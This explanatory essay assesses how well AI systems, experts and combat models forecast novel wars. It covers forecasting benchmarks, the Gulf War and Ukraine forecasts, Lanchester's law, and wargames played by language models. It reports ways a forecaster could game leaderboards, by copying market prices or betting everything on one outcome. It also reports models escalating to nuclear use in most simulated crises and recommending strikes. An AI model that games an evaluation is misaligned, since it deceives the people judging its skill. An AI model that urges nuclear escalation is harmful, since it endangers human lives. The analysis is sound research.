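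Telling the Future (2026), a newsletter by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, explains how AI systems forecast well. A year earlier, the forecaster had written that language models couldn't compete with the best people, partly because they lack the feel for events that people get from living. The forecaster now thinks that lack of feel matters less. People often rely on judgment because proper analysis would take too long, whereas an AI system can do a week's research in half an hour and base almost every part of a forecast on explicit historical frequencies. Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question, and for another it monitored Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels.

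The same abilities would help with the invented strait. A bot could search shipping notices and procurement records in several languages, and it could calculate base rates for many classes of comparable battles instead of just one. It could also revise hundreds of forecasts within minutes of the first drone attack. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, according to Hindustan Times, while FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes.

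This argument is strong when the outcome depends on public facts scattered across many documents. It is weaker when the outcome depends on the number of drones behind the coast, which may not be in any document. The hantavirus question was also only slightly new, since people know a good deal about how outbreaks spread. A tournament could test the harder cases by asking about weapons that nobody has used in battle, but it would need many such questions, and most would never resolve.

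### Copying the crowd

Paleka and colleagues point out that many benchmark questions come from sites where people have already published probabilities. A system that finds and repeats them will match the human crowd without forecasting anything. They suggest instead measuring how much a system improves on the crowd.

ForecastBench makes this problem measurable because its question sets include a recent market price for each market question. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated what a forecaster would score by submitting that price as the forecast, on a scale where 100 is perfect and always answering 50% scores 50.

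| Forecaster | Score on market questions |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own test models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who submits the price unchanged | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's best system | 76.6 |

Of the 527 forecasters that Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than they would have by copying the market price. None did significantly better than the price after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters do significantly better if each is tested alone, and testing them alone is reasonable because other people had singled them out before Dominus did the analysis. The best system therefore probably adds something to the market price.

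Secret operations have no prediction markets, so a system would have to forecast them without market prices. The score of 51.5 is probably too pessimistic an estimate of how well a good system would do this, because ForecastBench's test models lack the research tools that the leading systems use. FutureEval is more informative. Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots, so the bots can't have tied with the professionals by copying them. However, the bots could still read other people's predictions of the same events, and there may be few good predictions available before a new kind of war.

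### One bold guess

Questions asked in the same season often depend on the same event. Paleka and colleagues describe a system forecasting the politics of 2025 from September 2024, before the American presidential election. A good forecaster would consider both possible winners and average the results, but one who wants to top the leaderboard should pick one winner and answer every question as if that candidate had already won.

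A tournament about a possible war shows why this works. Suppose the chance of war is 50%, and there are 100 questions on topics such as oil prices, flights and sanctions. Each question has a 90% chance of resolving yes if war breaks out and a 10% chance if it doesn't. One forecaster allows for both outcomes and answers 50% every time. Another bets on war, and a third bets against it. The table gives their expected Brier scores.

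| Forecaster | Answer to every question | If war breaks out | If it doesn't | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allows for both | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Assumes war | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.73 | 0.41 |
| Assumes peace | 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.09 | 0.41 |

The careful forecaster has the best expected score but will almost never come first, because one of the gamblers always guesses right. Someone who hires the winner because of its score of 0.09 may get a forecaster whose expected score next time is a much worse 0.41. Asking 1,000 questions instead of 100 wouldn't help, because the answers would all depend on the same war.

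Holding several tournaments would help if each depends on a different event. To beat the careful forecaster over a series, a gambler has to guess right more than three quarters of the time. The gambler has a 50% chance of doing so in one tournament, 19% over five and about 5% over ten. For this reason, Paleka and colleagues recommend testing over several separate periods.

Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 contest who did this deliberately, structuring the answers to maximize the chance of winning. They don't know whether AI systems do the same, and doubt that current models are consistent enough to stick to one assumption. Even without such a strategy, among hundreds of entrants with different biases, a few will happen to be biased toward the correct outcome of whichever event matters most that season. The summer Cup included the price of oil, which the war with Iran affected.

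First place in the Cup is therefore weaker evidence than the tie in FutureEval, where each side's forecast combines ten forecasters. In spring, Metaculus also picked the ten bots by their scores on questions that the professionals didn't answer, which removes some of the luck. Some remains, because those questions came from the same months and a lucky assumption could have raised scores on both sets. The stronger evidence against luck is that the bots came almost as close to the professionals in spring, when they scored −1.25, as in summer.

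### Questions that suit the platform

Tournament organizers and market users choose questions that interest them and can be settled soon. Paleka and colleagues note that Polymarket leans towards cryptocurrency prices and sports, and that Manifold has many personal questions, such as whether somebody will go to the gym that day. Typical questions in FutureEval's spring round were how many cars Tesla would deliver and whether OpenAI would file to go public by mid-March. Many questions are also nearly settled by the time forecasters receive them. Dominus found that the market price was within five percentage points of 0 or 100 on half of ForecastBench's market questions.

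Forecasters usually do better on questions like these if they expect little change. Metaculus's standard instructions for its own bots include a reminder that good forecasters "put extra weight on the status quo outcome" because the world mostly changes slowly. One of those bots won the bot tournament in the first quarter of 2025. The advice is sound for most questions about war, too, but a tournament with hardly any revolutions can't show whether a bot would predict one.

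Progress in AI may be the closest thing to a test of whether forecasting skill carries over to unprecedented events, because AI's past has repeatedly been a poor guide to what came next. The blog Astral Codex Ten reported in November 2026 that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated this progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous math problems, by the end of the year. AI solved one within months. The usual method of starting from a historical base rate and adjusting it slightly seems to work less well here than reasoning from a big idea, such as the steady gains from training larger models.

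Some experts don't think these misses show any special weakness. Events with a 5% chance do sometimes happen, and the misses are all connected, so the forecasters may have shared one mistake about the event that mattered rather than made many separate ones. This is little comfort to someone planning a war, because misjudging a new weapon would likewise distort every forecast that depends on it.

Changing the instructions doesn't seem to fix the problem. Experts at the Forecasting Research Institute told Astral Codex Ten that when an AI forecaster is told to adopt the views of people who expect very fast progress, it raises all its estimates about AI without really working out what those views imply. A bot told to assume that drones have transformed naval warfare might likewise raise every estimate of ships lost, even for ships that stay out of the drones' range.

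### If A blockades B, will C intervene?

Military planners mostly need conditional forecasts, which give the probability of one event if another happens. Tournaments rarely include them. If country A never blockades country B, nobody can score a forecast of what country C would do in response, and a prediction market has to refund the bets. If each blockade has a 10% chance of happening, only about ten of 100 such questions can be scored.

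Astral Codex Ten reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year before the blog's November article. The systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions and seemed not to fully understand the conditional ones. Newer models are probably better, but the institute's experts expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on these questions. They were working on a new test, with results due in a few months. Parity on ordinary questions therefore doesn't yet extend to conditional questions, which a military staff would ask most often.

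A correct conditional forecast can also mislead someone who has to make a decision. Suppose there is an even chance that C is willing to fight for B. A's spies can partly tell, so A blockades B with a probability of 10% if C is willing and 50% if it isn't. Faced with a blockade, C intervenes with a probability of 80% if it is willing and 10% if it isn't. The conditional forecast is

P(C intervenes | A blockades B) = (0.5 × 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 0.22.

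This is the right figure for a shipping company that wants to know what will follow if a blockade begins. Most blockades happen when A has reason to think C will stay out, so a blockade is evidence that C is unwilling to intervene.

Now suppose A's leader wants to order a blockade for domestic reasons, whatever the spies report. The leader needs a causal forecast, meaning the probability that C intervenes if A imposes a blockade regardless of the circumstances that would normally lead to one. The blockade is no longer evidence about C, so the answer is

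0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45.

A leader who relied on the conditional forecast would think the risk of a wider war was half what it is.

The calculation also shows how to turn conditional forecasts into a causal one. The forecaster estimates what C would do in each possible state of the world, then weights each estimate by how likely that state was before A decided. Ten yes-or-no factors produce 1,024 states, far too many for a panel of people but manageable for an AI system. Astral Codex Ten reports that at least one company tries something like this, though nobody has studied how well it works. The method depends on listing the factors that influence both A and C, and in a new kind of war the important factor may be one nobody has thought of.

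Nobody can check a forecast of a blockade's effects by rerunning the real crisis without it. The Forecasting Research Institute is therefore using Freeciv, a computer strategy game in which players build civilizations. Researchers can load a saved game, change one thing, and play it forward many times to see what difference the change makes. Real wars are harder to predict than the game, but the experiment could show how much less accurate AI systems are at conditional and causal forecasts than at ordinary ones.

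### A 20% chance of regime change in Iran

In the spring of 2026, during the truce, The Economist asked RAND, an American think tank, to run a question about Iran through its new AI forecasting system, Integrated Strategic Forecasting. The system gave a 20% chance that the regime would collapse or be replaced by the end of the year. Many experts would have given less. The system had no classified intelligence, and RAND's staff didn't check the forecast's inputs or output, as they normally would for a government agency. Anthony Vassalo, RAND's head of prediction technology, called the system "the better crystal ball" that policymakers have long wanted.

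RAND describes Integrated Strategic Forecasting more broadly, as combining probability forecasts with scenario writing and a search for early signs of change. In *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, Agachi, Pasternak Jørgensen and Hickman describe it as combining scenario planning with forecasts from large groups of people. The AI system that The Economist consulted presumably automates part of this process.

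RAND's forecasting team often splits a big question into smaller ones. To judge whether Russia will invade a Baltic state by 2027, for instance, it might first ask how long Russia would need to rebuild its armored forces after the fighting in Ukraine ends. Forecasters answer the smaller questions with probabilities, which the team then combines. An invented breakdown for Iran could start with a 50% chance of mass protests, then a 35% chance that the regime falls if they happen and a 5% chance if they don't:

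0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.20.

Breaking the forecast down like this makes it easier to judge, because people can check by the end of the year whether the protests happened, even if the regime survives. It also shows that the 20% depends heavily on the 35%, which is a conditional forecast.

People have to agree on what counts as replacing the regime before they can score the 20% forecast. If generals pushed Mojtaba Khamenei aside and kept the rest of the state intact, people would disagree about whether the regime had been replaced.

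Iran's government was still in place in early December. If it lasts until the end of the year, the system's 20% forecast that it would fall will have a Brier score of 0.04, and a skeptic's 5% forecast will have a better score of 0.0025. But this would be only weak evidence for the skeptic, because survival is only about 1.2 times as probable under the skeptic's forecast (95% against 80%). Twenty such forecasts about different regimes would provide much stronger evidence. If the system gave each a 20% chance of falling, the skeptic gave each 5%, and none fell, the evidence would favor the skeptic by about 31 to 1. That ratio assumes the cases are independent, but a single regional war could threaten several governments at once.

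RAND could also check how the system updates. If it gave the 20% on May 1, the danger was spread evenly over the rest of the year, and no relevant news arrived, the probability should have fallen to about 2% by December 5, with less than four weeks left. If the system still gives 15% then, it should be able to cite a development that has made collapse more likely. RAND could run this check without waiting for the outcome or finding twenty comparable regimes, though it wouldn't prove that 20% was right in May.

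Publishing the forecast may change the outcome. Scognamillo warns that predictions of unrest will tempt some governments to crack down in advance. If Iran's rulers took the forecast seriously and arrested the people most likely to lead an uprising, the regime's survival would make even an accurate forecast look too high.

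## How well have experts and combat models predicted new kinds of war?

Poor forecasts from a language model would matter less if nobody else could do better. Experts and military planners made many forecasts about two wars that surprised them, the Gulf War of 1991 and Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. People remember both wars partly because the forecasts failed, so these cases can show how forecasters go wrong but can't be used to estimate how often they do.

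### Twenty thousand casualties in Kuwait

Iraq occupied Kuwait in August 1990. An American-led coalition drove it out early the next year after 38 days of bombing and four days of ground fighting. The table compares American losses with several forecasts, most of which appear in The Dupuy Institute's *Assessing the 1990-1991 Gulf War Forecasts* (2016).

| Forecaster | Method | US dead and wounded | US dead | Length |
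|---|---|---|---|---|
| US military medical staff, December | Not stated | 20,000 | 7,000 | Not stated |
| Barry Posen, November | Loss rates from earlier wars | 4,000 to 10,000 | 1,000 or more | About 20 days on the ground |
| Joshua Epstein, December | Combat model | 3,000 to 16,000 | 1,049 to 4,136 | 15 to 21 days on the ground |
| Trevor Dupuy, preferred plan | Combat model | 5,759 | 1,154 | 30 to 42 days in all |
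| John Mearsheimer, January | Judgment | Not stated | Fewer than 1,000 | A week or less |
| Actual combat losses | | 615 | 148 | 4 days on the ground, 42 in all |

The first official estimates probably assumed a frontal attack by a single army corps. The government chose a larger flanking attack instead, partly because it feared heavy losses, so the early forecasts may have helped prevent the losses they predicted. But this doesn't explain why, in mid-February 1991, the army's personnel command still expected 20,000 casualties in the first five days of combat. Anderson, in *Forecasting Approaches in Operations Desert Shield and Desert Storm*, attributes army planners' overestimates to their use of the doctrine of the period.

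Posen, a political scientist, took his loss rates from the Allies in Normandy in 1944 and the Israelis in 1967 and 1973. This is the ordinary base-rate method with sensible precedents, including one of the most lopsided victories of the century. The coalition lost fewer than one soldier in 3,000. *Victory Misunderstood* (Biddle, 1996) puts that at less than a tenth of Israel's loss rate in 1967, so even the most favorable of Posen's precedents would have given far too high a figure.

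Mearsheimer, another political scientist, forecast "fewer than 1,000" deaths by comparing the quality of the two armies, without using a combat model. The press praised his accuracy. His forecast was the best of these, but it covered every number from 0 to 999, and the most optimistic forecasts by Posen and Epstein were only just above that range.

The Los Angeles Times (1991) also listed the Center for Defense Information's forecast of at least 10,000 deaths among the failures. That forecast was for a 12-week drive to Baghdad, which the coalition never attempted, so nobody can tell how accurate it was.

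Dupuy, a military historian, described the Gulf War better than he predicted its casualties. The Dupuy Institute's *Assessing the TNDA 1990-91 Gulf War Forecast* (2016) points out that he and his colleagues had outlined a bombing campaign and a sweep through the western desert, much like the real plan. They had also warned that bombing alone might destroy the Iraqi army's ability to fight. But they made no casualty estimate for the combination of bombing and sweep, and they assumed that 480,000 Iraqis would face 435,000 coalition troops. Later figures put the Iraqis left to meet the ground attack at 200,000 to 220,000, against about 540,000 coalition troops.

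Dupuy also had to estimate the Iraqi army's skill. He had rated the Israelis 3.43 times as effective as the Iraqis in 1973, but he assumed the Iraqis had improved during their war with Iran in the 1980s. The Dupuy Institute calls this assumption an error. After the war, he corrected his assumptions and reran the model for the ground fighting, which gave 70 killed and 417 wounded. By then he knew the real losses and could have chosen assumptions to match them. He didn't publish the details, so this result is no better evidence than a backtest with leaked answers.

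### Sand, skill and thermal sights

Epstein defended his model by telling the Los Angeles Times that the Iraqis hadn't resisted. John Mueller's *The Perfect Enemy* also stresses poor Iraqi morale. Biddle accepts that conscripts near the border surrendered in large numbers, but estimates that 600 to 2,000 Iraqi tanks fought back. For comparison, the whole German army in Normandy had fewer than 500 tanks in July 1944.

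He doesn't think better equipment alone explains the result either. US Marines with tanks from the 1960s lost fewer tanks than the army did with its newest ones. In exercises in the Mojave Desert, American soldiers playing an enemy with Soviet tanks nearly always beat units that had the best American tanks.

Biddle argues instead that skill and technology multiplied each other's effects. Iraqi crews piled loose sand around their tanks instead of digging them into the ground, and their lookouts gave no warning of the attack. American crews had thermal sights that could pick out exposed tanks through a sandstorm, at distances where the Iraqis could see nothing. The sights would have been much less useful against tanks below ground level.

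He tested this with computer simulations of the Battle of 73 Easting, in which American cavalry destroyed an Iraqi brigade. Researchers had recorded the battle in enough detail that they could change one thing at a time and rerun the simulation.

| Change to the simulated battle | US armored vehicles lost |
|---|---|
| No change | 2 |
| Iraqis dig in and get warning | Almost 50 |
| Iraqis dig in but get no warning | 5 |
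| Iraqis get warning but don't dig in | About 2 |
| No US thermal sights, Iraqis make both mistakes | 16 |
| No US thermal sights, Iraqis get warning but don't dig in | 39 |
| US forces attack in a strung-out formation | More than 25 |

When the Iraqis make both mistakes, the Americans lose 14 fewer vehicles with thermal sights than without them. The difference rises to about 37 when the Iraqi lookouts do their job. A planner therefore couldn't assign the sights a fixed value when comparing the strength of the two sides.

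The simulation covers one short battle, and it is itself a combat model, run by people who knew the result. Biddle's explanation would also have been hard to use in advance, because a forecaster in 1990 would have needed to know that Iraqi lookouts would fail to send a message.

### Kyiv in three days

In early 2022, American intelligence agencies correctly predicted that Russia would invade Ukraine but badly misjudged how the war would go. General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, reportedly told Congress that Kyiv could fall within 72 hours, according to the Washington Examiner's *US officials concede errors on ‘will to fight’ in Afghanistan and Ukraine*. The Bulwark's *How Did the Experts Get Ukraine So Wrong?* quotes scholars who had expected Russia to overrun Kyiv "in a matter of hours". Russia attacked on February 24, failed to gain control of the air, and retreated from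 Kyiv after a few weeks.

Few experts gave probabilities, but forecasters on Metaculus did. On the first day of the war, they put the chance that Kyiv would fall by April 1 as high as 90%, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Ukraine Warcasting*. Kyiv didn't fall, so that forecast has a Brier score of 0.81, much worse than the 0.25 for answering 50%. The probability dropped to 69% on February 28, 14% on March 14 and 2% on March 21. The forecasters corrected their error in less than a month, but that was too late for a government deciding in January whether to send Ukraine weapons.

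Cohen and O'Brien (2024), in *The Russia-Ukraine War*, reviewed 181 pieces of analysis and found that several assumptions had been wrong. Many analysts relied on counts of troops and equipment. On paper, Russia had 900,000 active troops to Ukraine's 209,000, and 1,857 combat aircraft to 160. But Russia had gathered only about 175,000 soldiers at the border, which the historian Hew Strachan, in the report's prologue, calls far too few for a front of roughly 1,000 kilometers.

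Analysts said little about corruption or supply problems in the Russian army, and even less about the Ukrainian army, which had been fighting in the east since 2014. British officers had been training Ukrainian troops, but their reports went into a separate file and didn't reach the people making strategic assessments.

Recent wars also misled people. Some analysts compared the drive to Kyiv with the American advance on Baghdad in 2003, and many expected Russia to begin with an American-style bombing campaign. *U.S. intelligence agencies review what they got wrong on Russia's invasion* (Merchant and Lee, 2022) describes a private briefing in which someone asked whether Ukraine's president would resist like Winston Churchill or flee like Ashraf Ghani. Ghani's government in Afghanistan had collapsed six months before the invasion.

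Better knowledge of Russian military thinking might not have helped experts predict how the invasion would go. The think tank CNAS (2022) notes that the invasion plan ignored Russia's own doctrine, exercises and past operations, and didn't provide for a single overall commander. The analyst Nick Reynolds says in RUSI's *How Kyiv Has Withstood Russia's Attacks* (2022) that Russia's leaders had also expected Ukraine to collapse at once.

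Renz (2023), in *Western Estimates of Russian Military Capabilities and the Invasion of Ukraine*, disputes that the experts failed. She argues that a quick Russian victory was "far from a consensus view" among specialists. Many had warned about Russian logistics, morale and command. She blames policymakers and pundits for the exaggerated picture of Russian strength, which supported calls for more defense spending.

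The two sides chose their evidence after the outcome was known, and both quote the analyst Michael Kofman. Cohen and O'Brien quote an article from January 2022 in which he said that Russia could do "almost anything" militarily in Ukraine. Renz quotes his warning that it is hard to predict how an operation will end after the first move. Kofman gave no probability, so nobody can say how wrong he was.

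Edward Luttwak, a military strategist, was one of the few who argued repeatedly that Russia had too few troops to conquer Ukraine. He was right about that, but he also insisted that Russia wouldn't invade. Before the Gulf War, he warned Congress that thousands would die and called a ground attack on the Iraqi lines "madness". Someone who always expects the attacker to struggle would have been wrong in 1991 and right in 2022, so one correct forecast is little evidence of skill.

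### Lanchester's square law

The British engineer Frederick Lanchester published a simple model of combat in 1914. Two forces with A and B units shoot at each other. Each unit in the first force destroys enemy units at a constant rate a, and each unit in the second does so at a rate b:

dA/dt = −bB and dB/dt = −aA.

The quantity aA² − bB² stays constant during the battle, because its rate of change is 2aA(−bB) − 2bB(−aA) = 0. If it is positive at the start, the first force wins. The law squares the number of units but not their effectiveness, because a larger force both fires more shots and gives the enemy more targets.

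Suppose 40 warships fight 200 armed drone boats in the invented strait. The drone boats outnumber the warships five to one, so each warship must be more than 25 times as effective as a drone boat for the navy to win.

| Effectiveness of a warship compared with a drone boat | Survivors |
|---|---|
| 16 times | 120 drone boats |
| 20 times | 89 drone boats |
| 25 times | None on either side |
| 30 times | 16 warships |
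| 36 times | 22 warships |

The predicted winner depends on the effectiveness value chosen, and nobody knows that value for a weapon that has never been in battle. Trials would help, but Biddle's simulations show how much results can change outside a trial. The Americans destroyed 43 vehicles for each one they lost when the simulation included the Iraqi mistakes, and about 0.6 when it didn't. That is a change by a factor of about 70 with the same weapons on both sides. If a warship could be anywhere from 3 to 210 times as effective as a drone boat, which is also a 70-fold range, the navy might lose all 40 ships or only two or three.

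Miscounting the enemy can be just as serious, because Lanchester's law squares the error. Dupuy's troop numbers for the Gulf War had 1.1 Iraqi soldiers for each coalition soldier, while later figures have about 0.4. Dupuy used a different model, but in Lanchester's this error alone would make the Iraqis look about eight times too strong.

The law doesn't fit real battles well. The Dupuy Institute reports that Lanchester's equations failed when researchers tested them on data from Kursk and the Ardennes in the Second World War. These tests also need detailed records, like those of the 60 engagements from Italy in the institute's *The Lanchester Equations and Historical Warfare* (2018), and no such records exist for a new weapon. Planners can still use the law to identify what they need to find out, which in the invented strait is whether a warship is closer to 10 or to 50 times as effective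 as a drone boat.

### Predicting violence from past violence

Statistical systems predict where violence will occur and how much there will be. ACLED, a nonprofit, pays about 150 researchers to record political violence around the world. Its forecasting system, CAST, uses these records and other data, such as infant mortality and peace talks, to predict violent events up to six months ahead. For example, The Economist reports that CAST correctly predicted two battles, four attacks on civilians and no bombings in the Brazilian state of Ceará in July 2023. Criminal groups had already been fighting there.

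The other well-known system, VIEWS, comes from a team led by Håvard Hegre at the Peace Research Institute Oslo. It forecasts deaths from armed conflict month by month, up to three years ahead, for whole countries and small squares on the map. Hegre says nearby oil or diamonds increase the risk of conflict because successful rebels can expect to profit from them.

According to Katayoun Kishi, ACLED's chief data scientist, the best predictor of conflict is past conflict. Wars usually last more than a month, and the grievances and armed groups behind them last even longer. In an invented example, 20 regions had fighting last month and 200 did not. This month, fighting continues in 18 of the 20 and breaks out in 2 of the 200. Someone who predicts no change is right about 216 of the 220 regions, or 98%, but misses both outbreaks. A system that also predicts both outbreaks, but raises ten false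 alarms, is right about only 208 regions, or 95%, even though it is the only one of the two that could warn people about the new fighting.

This helps to explain why Scognamillo, the UN official, finds CAST and VIEWS useful only once fighting has begun. He is giving a user's judgment rather than a measured score, but even the fairly good system in the example is wrong in 10 of its 12 warnings. He also says the data often miss what sets off a crisis. For example, a change in how people see inequality may matter more than a change in inequality itself.

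Neither system could answer the question about the convoy, because the number of battles or deaths doesn't show who won. They could help estimate whether there will be fighting near the strait, especially if there was some last month.

### Which errors do they share?

Experts, equations and language models all rely on precedent. Posen used loss rates from 1944 and 1967, Dupuy built his model from past battles, and GPT-6 Astra almost always picked the familiar law of physics when it had no measurements. They also rely too heavily on what someone has counted or published. Analysts could look up the number of Russian tanks but not Ukraine's will to fight, and an equation can include morale only if somebody makes up a value for it.

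Language models learn from what experts write, so they can repeat their mistakes. A model trained on text up to January 2022 would probably have been trained on many of the analyses that Cohen and O'Brien reviewed. If it had also predicted that Kyiv would fall within days, its prediction would have added little independent evidence. Asking more experts might not have helped much either, since Cohen and O'Brien found that 10 to 20 analysts dominated the public discussion.

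Some errors are more typical of people, who have budgets and reputations to protect and may assume that an enemy will fight as their own army would. But people can also observe things that nobody has written down. Some of those who disagreed with the prevailing view of Ukraine were retired officers who had helped train its army.

An equation accounts only for the factors its author included, yet it can produce a figure as exact as 1,049 deaths. Its advantage is that anyone can see the assumptions, change one and recalculate the result.

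A language model's assumptions are harder to find because its explanation may not reflect how it arrived at the probability. The model may also be recalling the outcome of a past war, or it may give contradictory answers, as several models did on the eve of the war with Iran. Experts contradict themselves too, but a language model can do so within minutes and give a well-written argument for each answer.

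## What do wargames played by language models tell us about real wars?

Military staffs also prepare for new kinds of war with wargames, in which players command the two sides of an imagined conflict and an umpire decides the results of their moves. A language model can command a side, suggest moves to human players or act as the umpire. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (2024) describes Snow Globe, software in which models, people or both can carry out every stage of a game.

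The umpire's job is to make predictions. Suppose the navy's player sends ten merchant ships into the invented strait and the other player launches every drone at once. The umpire has to decide how many ships get through, which is almost the question that the model answered with 0.2. But an umpire usually announces a single outcome instead of a probability, and the players have to treat it as fact. If the umpire rules that three ships sink, the next turn starts with seven. An umpire's mistakes teach the players something false about the weapons, whereas a player's mistakes can make the game more realistic because real commanders make them too.

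### Twenty-one nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play wargames as leaders of nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games. Every turn, both players predicted the opponent's next move, announced what they intended to do, truthfully or not, and then chose an action without seeing the other's choice. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centers.

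At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets, in 20 of the 21 games (95%). The exception was a game GPT-5.2 played against itself. All-out nuclear war happened three times, but a model deliberately chose it only once. The other two times, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action, and a random "accident" built into the game turned it into all-out war. No model chose any of the eight actions that involved giving something up, even a symbolic gesture of restraint.

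The outcomes of these games were decided by a set of rules that rewarded escalation. Each action has a hidden value, from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. The side whose action has the higher value gains territory in proportion to the gap, and a side that gains enough territory wins. If one side launches a full-scale conventional assault (80) and the other fires a tactical nuclear weapon (450), the second side gains territory. A threat against cities is normally worth 850 but only 350 until someone has used a nuclear weapon, so a side that wants its threats to count in full has a reason to use one.

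The models weren't given these values, but they were told how territory changed after each turn. The briefings also encouraged escalation. One warned that failing to strike first "means certain destruction", and another awarded everything to whichever side held more territory after 15 turns. Models may have escalated simply because the game rewarded it. Payne reports that opponents backed down after only 25% of nuclear moves, including threats, and treats this as a challenge to theories of deterrence. But under these rules, a side that backed down while the other escalated lost territory.

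In a real crisis, the side with the more extreme weapon isn't guaranteed to gain ground, so the 95% figure is not an estimate of how likely a real crisis is to turn nuclear. Payne doesn't claim that it is. He calls the scenarios deliberately artificial and argues that such simulations are useful only if researchers calibrate them against what they know about human reasoning.

### Predicting the opponent

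Payne could also score hundreds of forecasts from his games, because each model had to predict its opponent's next action. Claude came within 50 points of the actual value 66% of the time, GPT-5.2 59% and Gemini 51%. This margin is generous at the lower end of the scale. Limited border probing has the value 50 and all-out conventional war has the value 100, so a model that predicted one when its opponent chose the other still counted as right. Always predicting that the opponent would repeat its last move might also score fairly well.

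The worst errors came when an opponent's habits changed. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was cautious and lost all four it played against the other models. In games with a deadline, it used nuclear weapons every time and won six out of eight. On the final turn of one of these, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2 had repeatedly threatened more than it carried out, and predicted a conventional attack. GPT-5.2 instead ordered several tactical nuclear strikes, which the accident rule turned into all-out war. Gemini had described GPT-5.2's past behavior correctly, but the approaching deadline changed that behavior, much as a new weapon can make an accurate record of old battles misleading.

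### Does the escalation come from the game or the training text?

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) used a simpler game and got different results. They are analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which researches nuclear weapons for the US government. Their models played Red and Blue, two nuclear-armed countries with a long-standing border dispute. The models set their own goals and described their moves in their own words instead of picking from a list.

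In the first version, the countries carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. In the second, League and Dawson gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the countries avoided both war and demonstrations. In the third, League and Dawson told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the countries used nuclear weapons. They suggest that escalation may come from the goals players are given rather than from the models, but they ran each version only a few times and say they can't yet tell which explanation is right.

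Panda and Reddie instead blame the literature that models learn from, which is skewed towards threats. They add that governments publicly exaggerate how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, since deterrence works only if enemies believe the threat. Officials express their doubts in private meetings, and few of these doubts reach the models' training text.

League and Dawson's first two versions are evidence against the simplest form of this explanation, because their models had presumably learned from much the same literature and still avoided war. But the third version doesn't refute the explanation. A model told to win a dispute may choose nuclear weapons because its training text describes them as a way to win.

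Payne's results suggest that both the game and the model matter. GPT-5.2 behaved very differently with and without a deadline, although the scenarios also differed in other ways. In the same scenario about a test of alliances, GPT-5.2 playing itself never went beyond hinting at nuclear weapons, while a game between Claude and Gemini reached threats against cities. Later training may matter too. A policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI) describes an earlier study in which every model escalated. The one that escalated most severely was the only one without further training on people's preferences. This fits Panda and Reddie's explanation, since that model was probably closest to the raw text it learned from, but a single model could differ for many other reasons.

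League and Dawson propose an experiment with one fixed version of one model and one scenario. The runs would vary whether players are given a goal or choose their own, and whether they pick moves from a list or choose freely. A few hundred runs should show how much the game's design affects the results, but not how much the training text does, because every run would use a model trained on the same text.

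To test that, researchers could train one copy of the model further on accounts of crises that ended in compromise. They would need to give a second copy the same amount of training on unrelated text, because extra training on any subject might change the model's behavior, as it may have done in WarAgent. The table shows the results researchers would expect if only one of the two explanations were true, using invented percentages of games that involve nuclear use.

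| Copy of the model | Instructions | If the game is the cause | If the text is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on unrelated text | Choose your own goal | 10% | 90% |
| Trained on unrelated text | Win the dispute | 90% | 90% |
| Trained on compromises | Choose your own goal | 10% | 30% |
| Trained on compromises | Win the dispute | 90% | 30% |

The answer probably lies between the last two columns, and 100 runs per row would show roughly where. Having people play under Payne's rules would also help. Payne cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues in which models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in an imagined crisis between the United States and China. If experts also used nuclear weapons in nearly every game under Payne's rules, the rules would be the obvious explanation.

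### Models as advisers

Panda and Reddie object that games between models provide data about models, while people still make the decisions in real wars. League and Dawson reply that leaders will increasingly use AI to help them decide. If a government takes advice from a model, other governments could run the same model through many simulated crises to learn what advice it tends to give. That would help them predict a real war even if the model is inaccurate about war.

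However, the advice may depend on details unrelated to the crisis. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models whether a nuclear-armed country should strike an opponent that couldn't defend itself. In one experiment, telling a model to reason in Japanese, with the rest of the prompt in English, cut the share of answers in favor of launching from 93% to 37%. Five of the models showed no such effect and recommended a launch in nearly every case. An analyst who tested a foreign government's model only in English could therefore misjudge the advice it gives that government.

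WARBENCH, the set of 136 disguised scenarios from conflicts since 1945, tests advice on how to fight a battle. Li and colleagues found that all nine models did worse when one side greatly outnumbered the other. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.95 out of 1 when the forces were fairly even and 0.76 when the ratio was above 3 to 1. DeepSeek-V3.2 fell from 0.88 to 0.60, and the small Llama-3.2-3B from 0.36 to 0.09. In the uneven battles, models often recommended retreating too early or making attacks that couldn't succeed. A battle between 200 drone boats and 40 warships would belong in this group if we only counted vessels.

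But the scores don't show which plans would have worked. Three experts in military law wrote the grading checklists, and three models (GPT-5.4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2) applied them. These models were also among the nine being tested, so each helped to grade its own plans. Li and colleagues compared model graders with human experts on 27 scenarios, and these three agreed with the experts in 85% to 93% of cases. However, that comparison covered violations of the laws of war, so it is only weak evidence that the models can judge tactics. No human officers wrote plans for the same battles, so the uneven battles may be harder for everyone. Many of them may involve insurgents or difficult terrain, which also lowered scores.

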